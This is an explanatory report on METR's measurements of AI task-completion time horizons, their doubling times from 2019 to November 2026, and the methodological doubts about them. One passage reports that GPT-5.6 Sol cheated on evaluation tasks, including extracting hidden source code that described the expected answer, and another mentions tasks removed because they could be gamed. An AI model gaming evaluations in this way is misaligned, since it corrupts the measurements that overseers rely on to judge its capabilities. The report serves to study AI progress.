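# METR's finding that AI time horizons doubled about every four months in 2024–2025

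## How METR calculates a time horizon and a doubling time

METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests what AI systems can do without human help. It measures a task's length by the time a skilled person needs to finish it, and it counts a model as able to complete tasks of a given length if the model succeeds about half the time. In March 2025 its researchers reported that the length of the software tasks AI models can complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019. On the same tasks, the models of 2024 and early 2025 seemed to be improving faster, with the length doubling roughly every four months.

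*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) uses human working time to get around a weakness of benchmarks, the fixed sets of problems on which researchers compare models. A benchmark score is the percentage of that benchmark's own problems a model solves, and models reach the top of each new benchmark faster than the last. No ordinary benchmark can compare GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, because GPT-2 would score zero on any test hard enough for Claude. Both can be compared by how long the tasks they complete take people. Human time is an imperfect guide to what is hard for an AI, though. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) points out that AI systems can quickly do some tasks that would take people an extremely long time, while the reverse is true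 of some simple spatial puzzles.

### The tasks and their human times

The March 2025 task set (Time Horizon 1.0, or TH1) has 170 tasks from three collections. Ninety-seven come from HCAST, which has problems in software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning that take people between one minute and 30 hours. Seven come from RE-Bench, a set of open-ended machine learning research problems that take about eight hours each. GPT-3 fails every task in both collections, so METR wrote 66 single-step tasks that take people 1 to 30 seconds in order to measure the early models. GPT-2 answers 40% of these correctly and GPT-3 answers 65%.

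One three-second task is to identify which of four files is a shell script, with "run.sh" among the choices. A one-minute task is to look up a simple fact on Wikipedia. A nine-minute task is to find a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation, and a 56-minute task is to write a script that converts data from one format to another, after working out the conversion rules from examples. One of the eight-hour tasks is to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster by writing custom code for a graphics chip. A program scores every answer.

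METR finds out how long a task takes by paying people to do it. These baseliners are professionals with about five years' experience on average, and they generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI models. Kwa and colleagues drew on more than 800 of their attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. METR counts only successful attempts and takes the geometric mean of their times, which is the *n*th root of the *n* times multiplied together. If one baseliner needs one hour and another needs four, the task's human time is two hours, whereas the ordinary average would be two and a half. The geometric mean suits these times because they spread out by factors rather than by fixed amounts. In a January note on the limits of the measure, METR (2026) estimates that ordinary averages would be about 25% longer.

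Leaving out failed attempts makes tasks look shorter than they are, especially long tasks, where often fewer than half of the baseliners succeed. Kwa and colleagues left them out anyway because many people failed for reasons that would not apply to an AI. Some lacked the expertise, some apparently got bored, and the pay scheme rewarded giving up early and moving on to an easier task. METR had no usable baseline for 21 HCAST tasks, so it relied on its researchers' estimates of how long they take. RE-Bench tasks all count as eight hours, and a model passes one by matching the average score of people who worked on it for seven to nine hours.

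The resulting task lengths are quite noisy. In a March note on modelling assumptions, METR (2026) estimates that 80% of single baselines fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of the researchers' estimates within a factor of four.

The baseliners are also new to the projects they work on. When METR gave contractors a few real issues from its own code, they took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintain that code. One fix took a maintainer five minutes and a contractor 81 minutes. So a "one-hour task" is one that takes a capable newcomer an hour, though it might take only a few minutes for someone who knows the code well.

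### From test results to a time horizon

Each AI model works inside a scaffold, a piece of software that lets it run commands and see the results, and makes about eight attempts at each task. Every attempt counts as a success or a failure. The success rate falls as human time rises, and METR describes that fall with an S-shaped (logistic) curve, fitted to each model separately:

p = σ((log h − log t) · β)

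Here p is the predicted probability that the model succeeds at a task, and t is the task's human time. The logistic function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability. Fitting the curve gives the model's h and β. The 50% time horizon is h, because when t equals h the bracket is zero and σ(0) is one half. The slope, β, sets how sharply p drops as tasks get longer.

METR fits the h and β that make the observed successes and failures most likely. Some tasks are similar, such as making a 3×3 crossword and a 5×5 one, so METR weights each task in a family of *n* by 1/√*n* to keep large families from dominating the fit.

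In METR's March 2025 results, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes. We can calculate the slope β from these two numbers by rearranging the formula to give the horizon at any success rate p as h · (1/p − 1)^(1/β), where h is the 50% horizon. At p = 0.8, the term in brackets is 1/4, so 15 = 59 · (1/4)^(1/β), and β = ln 4 / ln(59/15), or about 1.01. This value uses natural logarithms. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) restates the method in base 2, which makes the same slope 0.70.

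With β this close to 1, the formula is approximately p = h/(h + t). For a four-hour task, it gives 59/(59 + 240), or about 20%. It gives 87% for the nine-minute simulation bug, 51% for the data-conversion script and 11% for the eight-hour trading program. The curve somewhat overestimates success on long tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded in only 4% of its attempts at the eight-hour RE-Bench tasks, and METR's March 2025 announcement, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, put then-current models' success rate at under 10% for tasks of more than about four hours.

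A time horizon measures how difficult a task is by how long it would take a person, regardless of how long the AI spends on it. A one-hour horizon therefore does not mean that the AI can run unattended for an hour, as METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page where it keeps its current figures. When AI agents succeed, they are typically several times faster than people. An agent that works all night on something a person could do in an hour has completed a one-hour task at best. Short tasks also do not add up to a long one. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could divide them up.

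The 50% success rate is an average across tasks of similar length, some of which the model solves every time, some never, and some only sometimes. METR's example is GPT-5, an OpenAI model released in August 2025 with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time at about a third, failed every time at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

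Because the curve has only two adjustable numbers, the 50% and 80% horizons are not independent measurements. A few failures on very easy tasks make the fitted curve shallower, which lowers the 80% horizon and raises the 50% horizon. In March 2026 METR changed every failure by Claude Opus 4.6, then its top-scoring model, on tasks under 15 minutes into a success. The model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though this improved its results. METR found the effect substantial only for this model, whose horizon was close to the length of the longest tasks available.

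### From time horizons to a doubling time

The second fit starts from the horizons that the first one produced. METR takes the frontier models, meaning the most capable of their time, plots the logarithm of each one's horizon against the date its developer announced it, and draws the best straight line through the points:

log h = a + b · (release date)

A straight line on a logarithmic scale means exponential growth, with a doubling time of log 2 divided by b. The first fit ignores release dates, as Nguyen and Fithian stress, so the method doesn't force the horizons to grow exponentially. Their growth was still close to exponential. The line accounts for at least 96% of the variation in log horizon, and a linear or hyperbolic curve fits much worse.

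METR's March 2025 paper gives a doubling time of 212 days (95% interval 171 to 249) for models released from 2019 to early 2025, measured on TH1. The end points alone give a roughly similar figure. GPT-2 had a horizon of about two seconds, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 59 minutes some six years later, which is nearly eleven doublings at about 200 days each. A revised version of the paper, which adds OpenAI's o3 model, gives 207 days (166 to 240). METR (2026), which introduced a larger task set that January, again found a doubling time of about seven months.

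Growth over a year is 2 raised to the power of 365 divided by the doubling time in days. Modest differences in doubling time become large differences in growth:

| Doubling time | Doublings per year | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 249 days (upper end of the interval) | 1.5 | 2.8 times |
| 212 days (long-run trend) | 1.7 | 3.3 times |
| 171 days (lower end of the interval) | 2.1 | 4.4 times |
| 120 days (the faster, four-month rate) | 3.0 | about 8 times |

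The interval for the slope is fairly narrow, about 19% either way, even though the slope is calculated from horizons that have each historically been uncertain by a factor of about two in each direction. This is because the errors in the horizons are shared across models. Tasks that take humans the same time differ widely in how hard they are for AI, so if METR happened to pick easy ones at a given length, every model's horizon would come out too long. Multiplying all the horizons by the same factor raises the whole line on a logarithmic plot without changing its slope. METR calculated the interval by redoing the analysis 10,000 times on random resamples of the task families, tasks and attempts, and the line's height varied much more than its slope.

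Forecasts also depend more on the slope than on the horizons themselves. If every horizon were wrong by a factor of ten, the date at which models reach a given task length would shift by a little over three doublings, or about two years. Kwa and colleagues project forward from OpenAI's o1 model, which has a 39-minute horizon, to models that can do tasks that take a person a month. Halving the starting horizon delays that point by 0.6 years, while doubling the doubling time delays it by 4.8 years.

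Errors that vary with task length, however, do change the line's slope. Nguyen and Fithian found one possible error of this kind when they reanalysed METR's later set of 228 tasks. The time a task takes humans predicts its difficulty for AI well overall, but the relationship is nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon therefore takes a much smaller improvement than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

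The human times for the longest tasks are another possible source of error, because most of those tasks have no human baselines. METR thinks this hardly affects the long-run trend, which covers task lengths that differ by a factor of about 10,000. A trend fitted to only a year or two of models covers a much smaller range, so the same error can affect it more. Tom Cunningham, a researcher at METR, has pointed out that a consistent error in the lengths of long tasks could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025.

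## The evidence for a faster rate in the March 2025 data

Two recent models, OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, lay above the line METR had fitted to models since 2019, which was the first sign of a speed-up. Kwa and colleagues thought progress might have become faster in 2024, but with so few models they could not easily tell the gap from noise.

The gap remained when Kwa and colleagues changed parts of the method. In one check, they gave models partial credit on tasks scored between 0 and 1, which the main analysis counts as either successes or failures. This raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon from 59 minutes to nearly two hours. However, the check is biased towards finding a speed-up, because an average score of 0.5 is usually easier to reach than human-level performance half the time, and partial scores are mostly found on longer tasks. They therefore think partial credit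 overstates the horizons of recent models, and probably the slope too.

### The fits to recent models

The paper has several fits, which use different models and tasks.

| Models | Tasks | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2025 | All of TH1 | 212 days (207 in the revised paper) |
| 2023 to 2025 | TH1 without the single-step tasks | About 170 days |
| 2024 | All of TH1 | 104 days (143 in the revised paper) |
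| 2024 | TH1 without the single-step tasks | About three months |
| Late 2023 to 2024 | SWE-bench Verified | About 70 days |

The figure of 170 days comes from the revised paper's estimate that growth on those tasks was about 20% faster than the six-year trend.

The original paper estimated a doubling time of 104 days for the 2024 models on the full task set. The revised version, which added "Software" to the title and o3 to the models, estimates 143 days. The horizon would grow about elevenfold in a year at the first rate and about sixfold at the second. Both rates are faster than the long-run trend, but the second is much closer to it. Kwa and colleagues say in the revised paper that they have low confidence in a trend for 2024 and 2025 alone because it has only seven frontier models, compared with six in the original.

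The shortest doubling time, 70 days, is also the least trustworthy. It comes from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark of real problems from open-source software projects. The benchmark's creators had contractors sort the problems into four groups by how long they would take an engineer who had spent a few hours getting to know the code. Kwa and colleagues then assigned a single time to each group. For example, they counted every problem marked "under 15 minutes" as 3.9 minutes and every one marked "one to four hours" as two hours.

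They then paid baseliners to try a few of the problems. Four from the shortest group took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes, a geometric mean of 33 minutes, which is more than eight times the assumed length. Two from the "one to four hours" group took between two and three hours each, close to the assumed length. The assumed times for easy problems are much too short, while those for harder ones seem about right, although this is a tiny sample. Early models mostly solve easy problems, so the mistake makes them look worse than they were and steepens the trend line.

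Two models that Kwa and colleagues tested on both sets of tasks show the size of the effect. On SWE-bench Verified, the November 2023 version of OpenAI's GPT-4 has a horizon of 1.2 minutes and o1 has one of 51 minutes, a doubling about every 73 days. On METR's own tasks, the same models have horizons of 8.6 and 39 minutes, a doubling about every 180 days. So SWE-bench Verified supports the view that growth was exponential, but it is poor evidence for how fast growth was.

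### Where the four-month figure came from

The two doubling times for 2024 models fall on either side of four months, at about 3.4 months (the original 104 days) and 4.7 months (the revised 143 days). An appendix to the paper plots one trend line for 2024 and 2025 and another for all the years. In it, Kwa and colleagues suggest that if the faster growth continues, later work should use change-point analysis, a statistical test of whether a trend's slope has really changed.

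Other writers have reported the faster rate with less caution. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) credits the March 2025 paper with identifying a potential change "from 7 months to 4 months" in 2024. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarizing an MIT Technology Review article, says METR's original plot showed a doubling every four months, without calling the change potential or distinguishing between the two lines. The main line on that plot shows a doubling every seven months.

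### How much the rate depends on the choice of models

With so few models, the slope depends heavily on which ones come first and last. Kwa and colleagues published enough individual horizons to show this. The next table gives the doubling time between pairs of models, calculated from their horizons on TH1 and their release dates. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024.

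| First model | Last model | Days between | Growth in horizon | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, November 2023 version (8.6 minutes) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (59 minutes) | 476 | 6.9 times | 171 days |
| GPT-4o (9.2 minutes) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (59 minutes) | 287 | 6.4 times | 107 days |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (18 minutes) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (59 minutes) | 249 | 3.2 times | 147 days |
| GPT-4o (9.2 minutes) | o1 (39 minutes) | 206 | 4.3 times | 98 days |
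| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (18 minutes) | o1 (39 minutes) | 168 | 2.2 times | 152 days |

Most of the variation comes from GPT-4o. It was barely better on these tasks than a version of GPT-4 from six months earlier, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released only 38 days later, had twice GPT-4o's horizon. A trend that starts with GPT-4o therefore includes this jump but leaves out the slow months before it. Starting at Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead lengthens the doubling time by 40 days, and starting at the earlier GPT-4 lengthens it by 64 days.

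Fitting a line through several models reduces this problem but does not remove it. A least-squares line through GPT-4o, o1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the two 2024 versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet gives a doubling time of about 118 days, very close to four months. But the usual 95% interval for that estimate runs from about 82 to 209 days, so its slow end almost reaches the long-run doubling time of 212 days. The interval is only a rough guide because it treats each model's distance from the line as independent noise, but it shows that five points leave the doubling time very uncertain.

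In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025) put the doubling time for 2024 at more like 185 days, compared with about 210 historically. This is close to the 180-day doubling time from the November 2023 version of GPT-4, the best tested model at the start of the year, to o1, the best at the end. A fit to models *released* in 2024 leaves out that starting point. So even for the same calendar year, the estimated speed-up can range from slight to a doubling of the rate, depending on which models are included.

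### Whether the measurement could have caused the speed-up

Even a precise estimate of the slope would not prove that AI progress itself had become faster. The time horizon would also grow faster if the models improved steadily but reached a range of task lengths where each improvement lengthened the horizon more.

The nearly flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between about 2 and 30 minutes is such a range. They tested METR's assumption that a task's difficulty for AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of its human time. In the simpler of their two new models, the odds of success follow

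log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β · f(log₂ t)

where α is the AI's ability, β is a slope that all the AIs share, and f is a flexible curve that converts human time into difficulty. METR's method amounts to making f a straight line. The second model also lets tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian fitted the models to results from 26 AIs and found that they predicted held-out data better than the straight line did.

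An AI's 50% horizon is the value of t at which α equals β · f(log₂ t). Where f is nearly flat, a small increase in α produces a much longer horizon.

The flat range may be partly due to how METR timed people. Its researchers watched recordings of 50 baseline attempts and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people often spent a quarter to three quarters of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. Differences in human time between such tasks may therefore be a poor measure of how hard the work is.

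Several of the 2024 models were in this range, with GPT-4o at 9 minutes and the two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 18 and 29. It is therefore reasonable to infer that some of their apparent speed-up came from the scale. If so, growth should have slowed again once models passed 30 minutes.

The March 2025 data contain some evidence against this explanation. The horizon hardly moved between November 2023 and May 2024, even though it was inside the flat range, where any progress should have looked fast. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then doubled the 29-minute horizon of the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 125 days, and almost all of that increase was above the flat range. That is still roughly the four-month rate, although it rests on only two models. The flat range also comes from METR's later task set, so its limits may differ slightly on TH1.

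Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, and their curve is close to METR's straight line outside the flat range. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) also considers models in which a task's difficulty for AI can differ from the time it takes humans. METR thinks the effect is unclear but relatively unlikely to move the results outside their existing confidence intervals. Those intervals are wide, so a change within them could still matter to a one-year trend.

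Another measure of AI progress sped up in 2024. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* combines many benchmarks into a single scale of capability without using data on how long tasks take humans. Its best-fitting break is in April 2024, when the rate of improvement rises from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year, a 1.95-fold increase. Shortening METR's doubling time from seven months to four would be a 1.75-fold increase in the rate. The paper's increase is just below its twofold threshold for an acceleration, but the timing and size are similar to METR's.

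This agreement is weaker evidence because the two measures could share a flaw. Both join easier tests to harder ones, and the harder tests may separate good models from slightly better ones more sharply. Suppose a long task consists of 20 steps that must all go right. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time will finish the task 36% of the time, while one that gets each step right 98% of the time will finish it 67% of the time. On a test of single steps, the same improvement would only raise the score from 95% to 98%. Steady progress can therefore look like acceleration as models move from short tests to long ones. New reasoning benchmarks, which arrived at about the same time as models trained to reason, could have the same effect on a combined index.

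The obvious place to look for this problem in METR's data is the boundary between the single-step tasks and HCAST, whose tasks start at about a minute. Kwa and colleagues noticed that success rates jump there. But when they excluded the single-step tasks, the doubling time for the 2024 models was still about three months, so the boundary cannot fully explain the faster rate. A gradual change within HCAST in how sharply tasks separate models would be harder to detect.

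Errors in the human times are unlikely to explain the faster rate. METR's main analysis treats each task's human time as if it were known exactly. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, dropped this assumption and allowed for failed attempts, the small number of attempts per task and tasks that no baseliner completed. Counting the failures raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a consistent error as large as the typical difference between baseliners would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But doubling times moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, which is too little to turn seven months into four.

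ErnestScribbler could not test whether stronger baseliners had worked on the harder tasks, and has asked METR for the data. If they had, the times recorded for those tasks would be too short, because an ordinary professional would have needed longer. Correcting the times would lengthen the newest models' horizons most and make growth look faster. METR also leaves out failed attempts, which has a similar effect, and Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that they may therefore be underestimating the pace of improvement.

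If, for example, hour-long tasks should count as two hours, but METR's times for tasks of ten minutes or less are correct, the doubling time from GPT-4o to Claude 3.7 Sonnet would fall by more than a quarter, from 107 days to 78. The doubling time from GPT-2 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet would fall by less than a tenth.

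## Whether later models kept to the faster rate

Later models have mostly improved at about the four-month rate, but METR's estimates became much less precise as the models caught up with its hardest tasks. The table lists the main 50% horizons, with 95% intervals in brackets. TH1.1 is the larger task set that METR introduced in January 2026.

| Model | Released | Horizon on TH1 | Horizon on TH1.1 |
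|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 56 minutes (28–94) | 60 minutes (32–106) |
| o3 | April 2025 | 94 minutes (48–165) | 121 minutes (74–201) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 138 minutes (68–281) | 214 minutes (117–480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 289 minutes (110–1,268) | 320 minutes (170–729) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | Not measured | About 12 hours (5.3–66) |
| Claude Mythos Preview | By May 2026 | Not measured | No reliable figure |

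The 2025 figures come from METR's comparison of the two task sets. Ajeya Cotra (2026) gave the estimate for Opus 4.6 in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, shortly after joining METR.

### The models of 2025

OpenAI's o3 came out 51 days after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and its horizon on TH1 was two-thirds longer. Growth then slowed to a doubling time of about 204 days, with the horizon rising by less than half in the 113 days from o3 to GPT-5.

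Shortly after GPT-5's release, Greenblatt estimated a doubling time of about 135 days so far in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 days historically. Greenblatt had thought it plausible that horizons would reach eight hours by then, but GPT-5 fell far short. The data also seemed consistent with a one-time jump at o3, followed by a return to near the old rate. Greenblatt expected doubling times of about 170 days over the next two years.

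Claude Opus 4.5 came out 109 days after GPT-5 and had twice its TH1 horizon, which made that rate look too slow. But the estimate for Opus 4.5 was uncertain, with a confidence interval that went up to 21 hours. Opus 4.5 had improved on long tasks without becoming more dependable on short ones. Its 80% horizon was only about half an hour, no better than that of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which OpenAI had released the same month.

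### The January 2026 revision

To make TH1.1, METR added 73 HCAST tasks, removed 15 and revised 53. Most of the tasks it removed or revised had confusing instructions, faulty scoring or an easy way to cheat. The total rose from 170 to 228, and the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR also moved its tests to Inspect, evaluation software from the UK AI Security Institute, and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models.

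| Models released | Doubling time on TH1 | Doubling time on TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 197 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The long-run trend barely moved, partly because METR reused the TH1 results for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. The recent trends became steeper because the estimates for older models fell while those for newer ones rose. Horizon estimates fell by 35% and 57% for two versions of GPT-4, and rose by 55% for GPT-5 and 11% for Opus 4.5. For models since 2023, the upper end of the interval for the doubling time is now 161 days, well short of seven months.

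GPT-4o has a large effect on the trend since 2024, as it did in the March 2025 data. Its horizon fell from 9.2 minutes to about 5 with the new tasks and software. Calculated from the end points alone, the doubling time from GPT-4o to Opus 4.5 drops from 113 days to 93, which is close to the change in METR's own fit. If GPT-4o had kept its old horizon, the doubling time would have dropped only to 109 days. By this rough calculation, GPT-4o's lower score steepened the trend more than Opus 4.5's higher score did.

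The two task sets differ on which part of 2025 had faster growth. On TH1, the doubling time fell from 204 days between o3 and GPT-5 to 102 days between GPT-5 and Opus 4.5. On TH1.1, it rose from 137 days to 188. Over the whole period from o3 to Opus 4.5, the doubling time was 137 days on TH1 and 158 days on TH1.1, so growth was slower than the four-month rate but clearly faster than the long-run trend.

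METR considers TH1.1 an improvement but thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty, so the two task sets don't measure quite the same thing. The human times for the longest tasks are also less reliable than before, because METR had measured times for only 5 of the 31 in TH1.1, compared with 6 of the 14 in TH1, and estimated the rest.

### Claude Opus 4.6 and saturation

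The year from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.6 is a useful test of the two rates. Both models lie above the range of 2 to 30 minutes in which Nguyen and Fithian found that horizons grow too easily, and METR measured both on TH1.1. They came out about 11.4 months apart. Starting from 60 minutes, the predictions for Opus 4.6 are:

- seven-month doubling: 1 hour × 2^(11.4/7) ≈ 3.1 hours
- four-month doubling: 1 hour × 2^(11.4/4) ≈ 7.2 hours

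METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours, which implies a doubling every 3.2 months. The interval of 5.3 to 66 hours includes the horizon predicted by a four-month doubling time and excludes the one predicted by a seven-month doubling time. Even at the low end of the interval, the doubling time would be 4.7 months.

This comparison treats Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 60-minute horizon as exact. If its true horizon were 106 minutes, the top of its interval, the seven-month prediction would rise to 5.5 hours and would just fit the later model's result. But that would require Claude 3.7 Sonnet's estimate to be too low and the later model's to be too high. This is unlikely because both models did largely the same tasks, so an error that lengthened one estimate would tend to lengthen the other.

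Starting from o3 instead is a harder test because it leaves out the jump that Greenblatt suspected was a one-off. The doubling time from o3 to Opus 4.6 is about 115 days on METR's central estimate, but 212 days at the bottom of the interval, which is exactly the long-run rate. The Opus 4.6 result makes a return to the old rate after o3 less likely but doesn't rule it out.

The interval is so wide because the task set was close to saturation. METR needs failures as well as successes to locate the point on its curve where a model succeeds half the time. When an ordinary benchmark saturates, the best models' scores bunch together near the maximum. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) explains that a time horizon estimate instead loses its upper limit. The hardest tasks in TH1.1 take people about 30 hours, and Opus 4.6 solved some of them.

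At that point, the tasks give little information about a model's horizon. With a slope near 1, like Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, the chance of success is roughly h/(h + t), where h is the model's horizon and t is the task's length. A model with a 12-hour horizon would then succeed at 43% of 16-hour tasks and a model with a 24-hour horizon at 60%, a difference of about two tasks in ten. Joel Becker of METR, who remembered the Opus 4.6 estimate as 14 and a half hours, told Lee that adding or removing a single task might have changed it to 8 or 20.

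In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its page of current figures, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable on TH1.1. This is a limit of the tasks, not a sign that AI progress stopped at 16 hours. A model measured at 20 hours on this set could be much weaker or much stronger than that figure suggests.

In one of two evaluations in June, METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model METR had tested had solved, so the tasks could not set an upper limit on its abilities. METR judged the results, together with a little extra evidence from Anthropic, consistent with "a roughly on-trend capability advancement". This is weak evidence about the growth rate, because without an upper limit METR could not rule out faster growth.

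METR (2026) had a different problem with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which it caught cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same standard scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Its measured horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and treated such attempts, so adding more long tasks would not have been enough to produce a reliable figure.

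### The November 2026 update

METR responded to saturation with a second generation of tasks, TH2. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) reported that horizons doubled every 3.6 months across TH1.1 and TH2, a rate of about tenfold a year.

Newsroom America reports that the new set includes tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than any in the original, as well as more open-ended work. The update also covers tasks that call for research judgment, on which models did much worse.

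The 3.6-month doubling time can't be compared directly with the 89-day doubling time for models since 2024 on TH1.1, because the tasks and models differ. But it is good evidence that the fast growth of 2024 and 2025 was not just a brief run of strong releases. The 170-day doubling time Greenblatt expected now looks too long.

The human times for the longest tasks are a weak point, because METR can't easily pay people to do tasks that last for weeks. Lee estimates that a 160-hour baseline would cost $8,000 or more, and many programmers would have to leave their jobs to do one. If METR's estimates for these tasks are too high, the trend is too steep.

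The 21 months from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to the November update contain 5.8 doublings at 3.6 months each, but only three at seven months. For such an error to explain the difference, METR would have to be overestimating the length of the longest tasks about sevenfold while getting the hour-long tasks right. If the longest tasks were half as long as METR thinks, the doubling time would still be about 4.4 months. Individual estimates can easily be wrong by a factor of two or more, but a sevenfold error shared across the longest tasks would be surprising.

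### Evidence from other benchmarks

In *How does time horizon vary across domains?* (July 2025), METR compared nine benchmarks and found a median doubling time of about four months, with a range from 2.5 to 17 months. METR describes the trends outside its own tasks as similarly exponential but at very different levels. The median gives some support to the four-month figure because it doesn't depend on METR's choice of tasks, but the range is a reason not to apply that figure to every kind of work.

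Most benchmarks lack measured human times, so a comparison like this has to approximate them. Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE*, tried to avoid the problem by working out a task's length from which models solve it. In their model, the probability of success is

P = σ(a · (θ − b))

where θ is a model's ability, b is a task's difficulty and a is how sharply the task separates strong models from weak ones. They fitted this to results from METR's tasks and four other benchmarks. On METR's 170 original tasks, difficulty rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of human time, and each extra unit of difficulty meant a task about 2.26 times as long. They then used that line to convert difficulty into human time on the other benchmarks without timing anyone.

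Liu and colleagues' conversion worked fairly well where they could check it. On Cybench, a set of cybersecurity challenges, 92% of the predicted times were within a factor of two of the fastest human team's time. Using the best model in each two-month period, they found that the time horizon doubled about every six months and that the current best was about two hours. Their top model, Claude Opus 4.5, has a horizon of about five hours on METR's tasks.

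BRIDGE therefore supports exponential growth but not the four-month rate. Its time scale comes from TH1, so it is not a fully separate check. Fitting a single line through the whole period could also average slow early growth with faster recent growth. Still, its benchmarks cover a broader mix of work, including machine learning competitions and professional tasks from 44 occupations, which may partly explain the lower horizon.

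### Why growth sped up and whether it can last

The usual explanation for the speed-up is reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives a reward when it succeeds. This works best on tasks whose results a program can check, such as code and maths, and METR's original tasks are all of this kind. OpenAI's first "reasoning model", o1, was one of the first two models to rise above the long-run trend.

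There is a good argument that this was a one-time gain. When reinforcement learning takes up 1% of a developer's training computation, the developer can increase it tenfold and add only 9% to the total. Once it takes up half, even doubling it adds 50%. After that, reinforcement learning can grow only about as fast as total training computation. Greenblatt also suggested that more of this training on the same underlying model might bring diminishing returns.

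One forecast from early 2026 predicted on this basis that growth would begin to slow that year and return to seven-month doublings in 2027. Even if the speed-up were temporary, two years of doubling every 3.5 months would produce horizons about ten times longer than two years of doubling every seven months, and that difference would remain after growth slowed.

The November result counts against the first part of the forecast, since a doubling time of 3.6 months is almost the same as before. It does not settle the second part. A single trend line fitted to several years of models would change little if growth had slowed only in the last few months, and under the forecast, growth would not fully return to the old rate until 2027.

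Another possible explanation is that developers trained their models on the few kinds of task that affect METR's score. TH1 had only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, and the best models' horizons were in that range for most of 2025. Many of the longer ones were cybersecurity exercises, which developers can easily train models on. Critics argued that such training could lengthen a model's horizon without making it much better at software work in general.

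The results for Opus 4.5 do not fit that account well. It solved only about a quarter of the tasks between two and four hours but about half of those between four and sixteen, so it did not do best in the supposedly trainable range. But these results also make its 50% horizon a poor summary of what it can do, because METR's method assumes that success falls as tasks get longer.

TH1.1 is another partial check on whether developers trained narrowly on the old tasks. If they had, the new tasks should have lowered the latest models' horizons, but the horizons of GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 both rose. But the added tasks also came from HCAST and are scored automatically, so they can't show how far the gains extend beyond that type of work.

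By late 2026, AI systems were speeding up the research that produces their successors. This was another possible cause of the faster rate, and it could last longer than the growth of reinforcement learning. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would not have surprised METR. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If time horizons grew at twice their long-run rate, they would double every 3.5 months.

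That match with the November figure could be a coincidence. The estimate concerns one company in October 2026, so it can't explain why horizons began growing faster in 2024. Outsiders also can't check most of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation.

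## What the faster rate implies for automating long tasks

In March 2025, METR extrapolated its trend to a task that takes a person a month, or 167 working hours. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 59 minutes that February, and reaching 167 hours from there takes log₂(167 × 60 / 59), or about 7.4, doublings. The horizon would reach a month in June 2029 if it doubled every 212 days, or in August 2027 if it doubled every 120 days.

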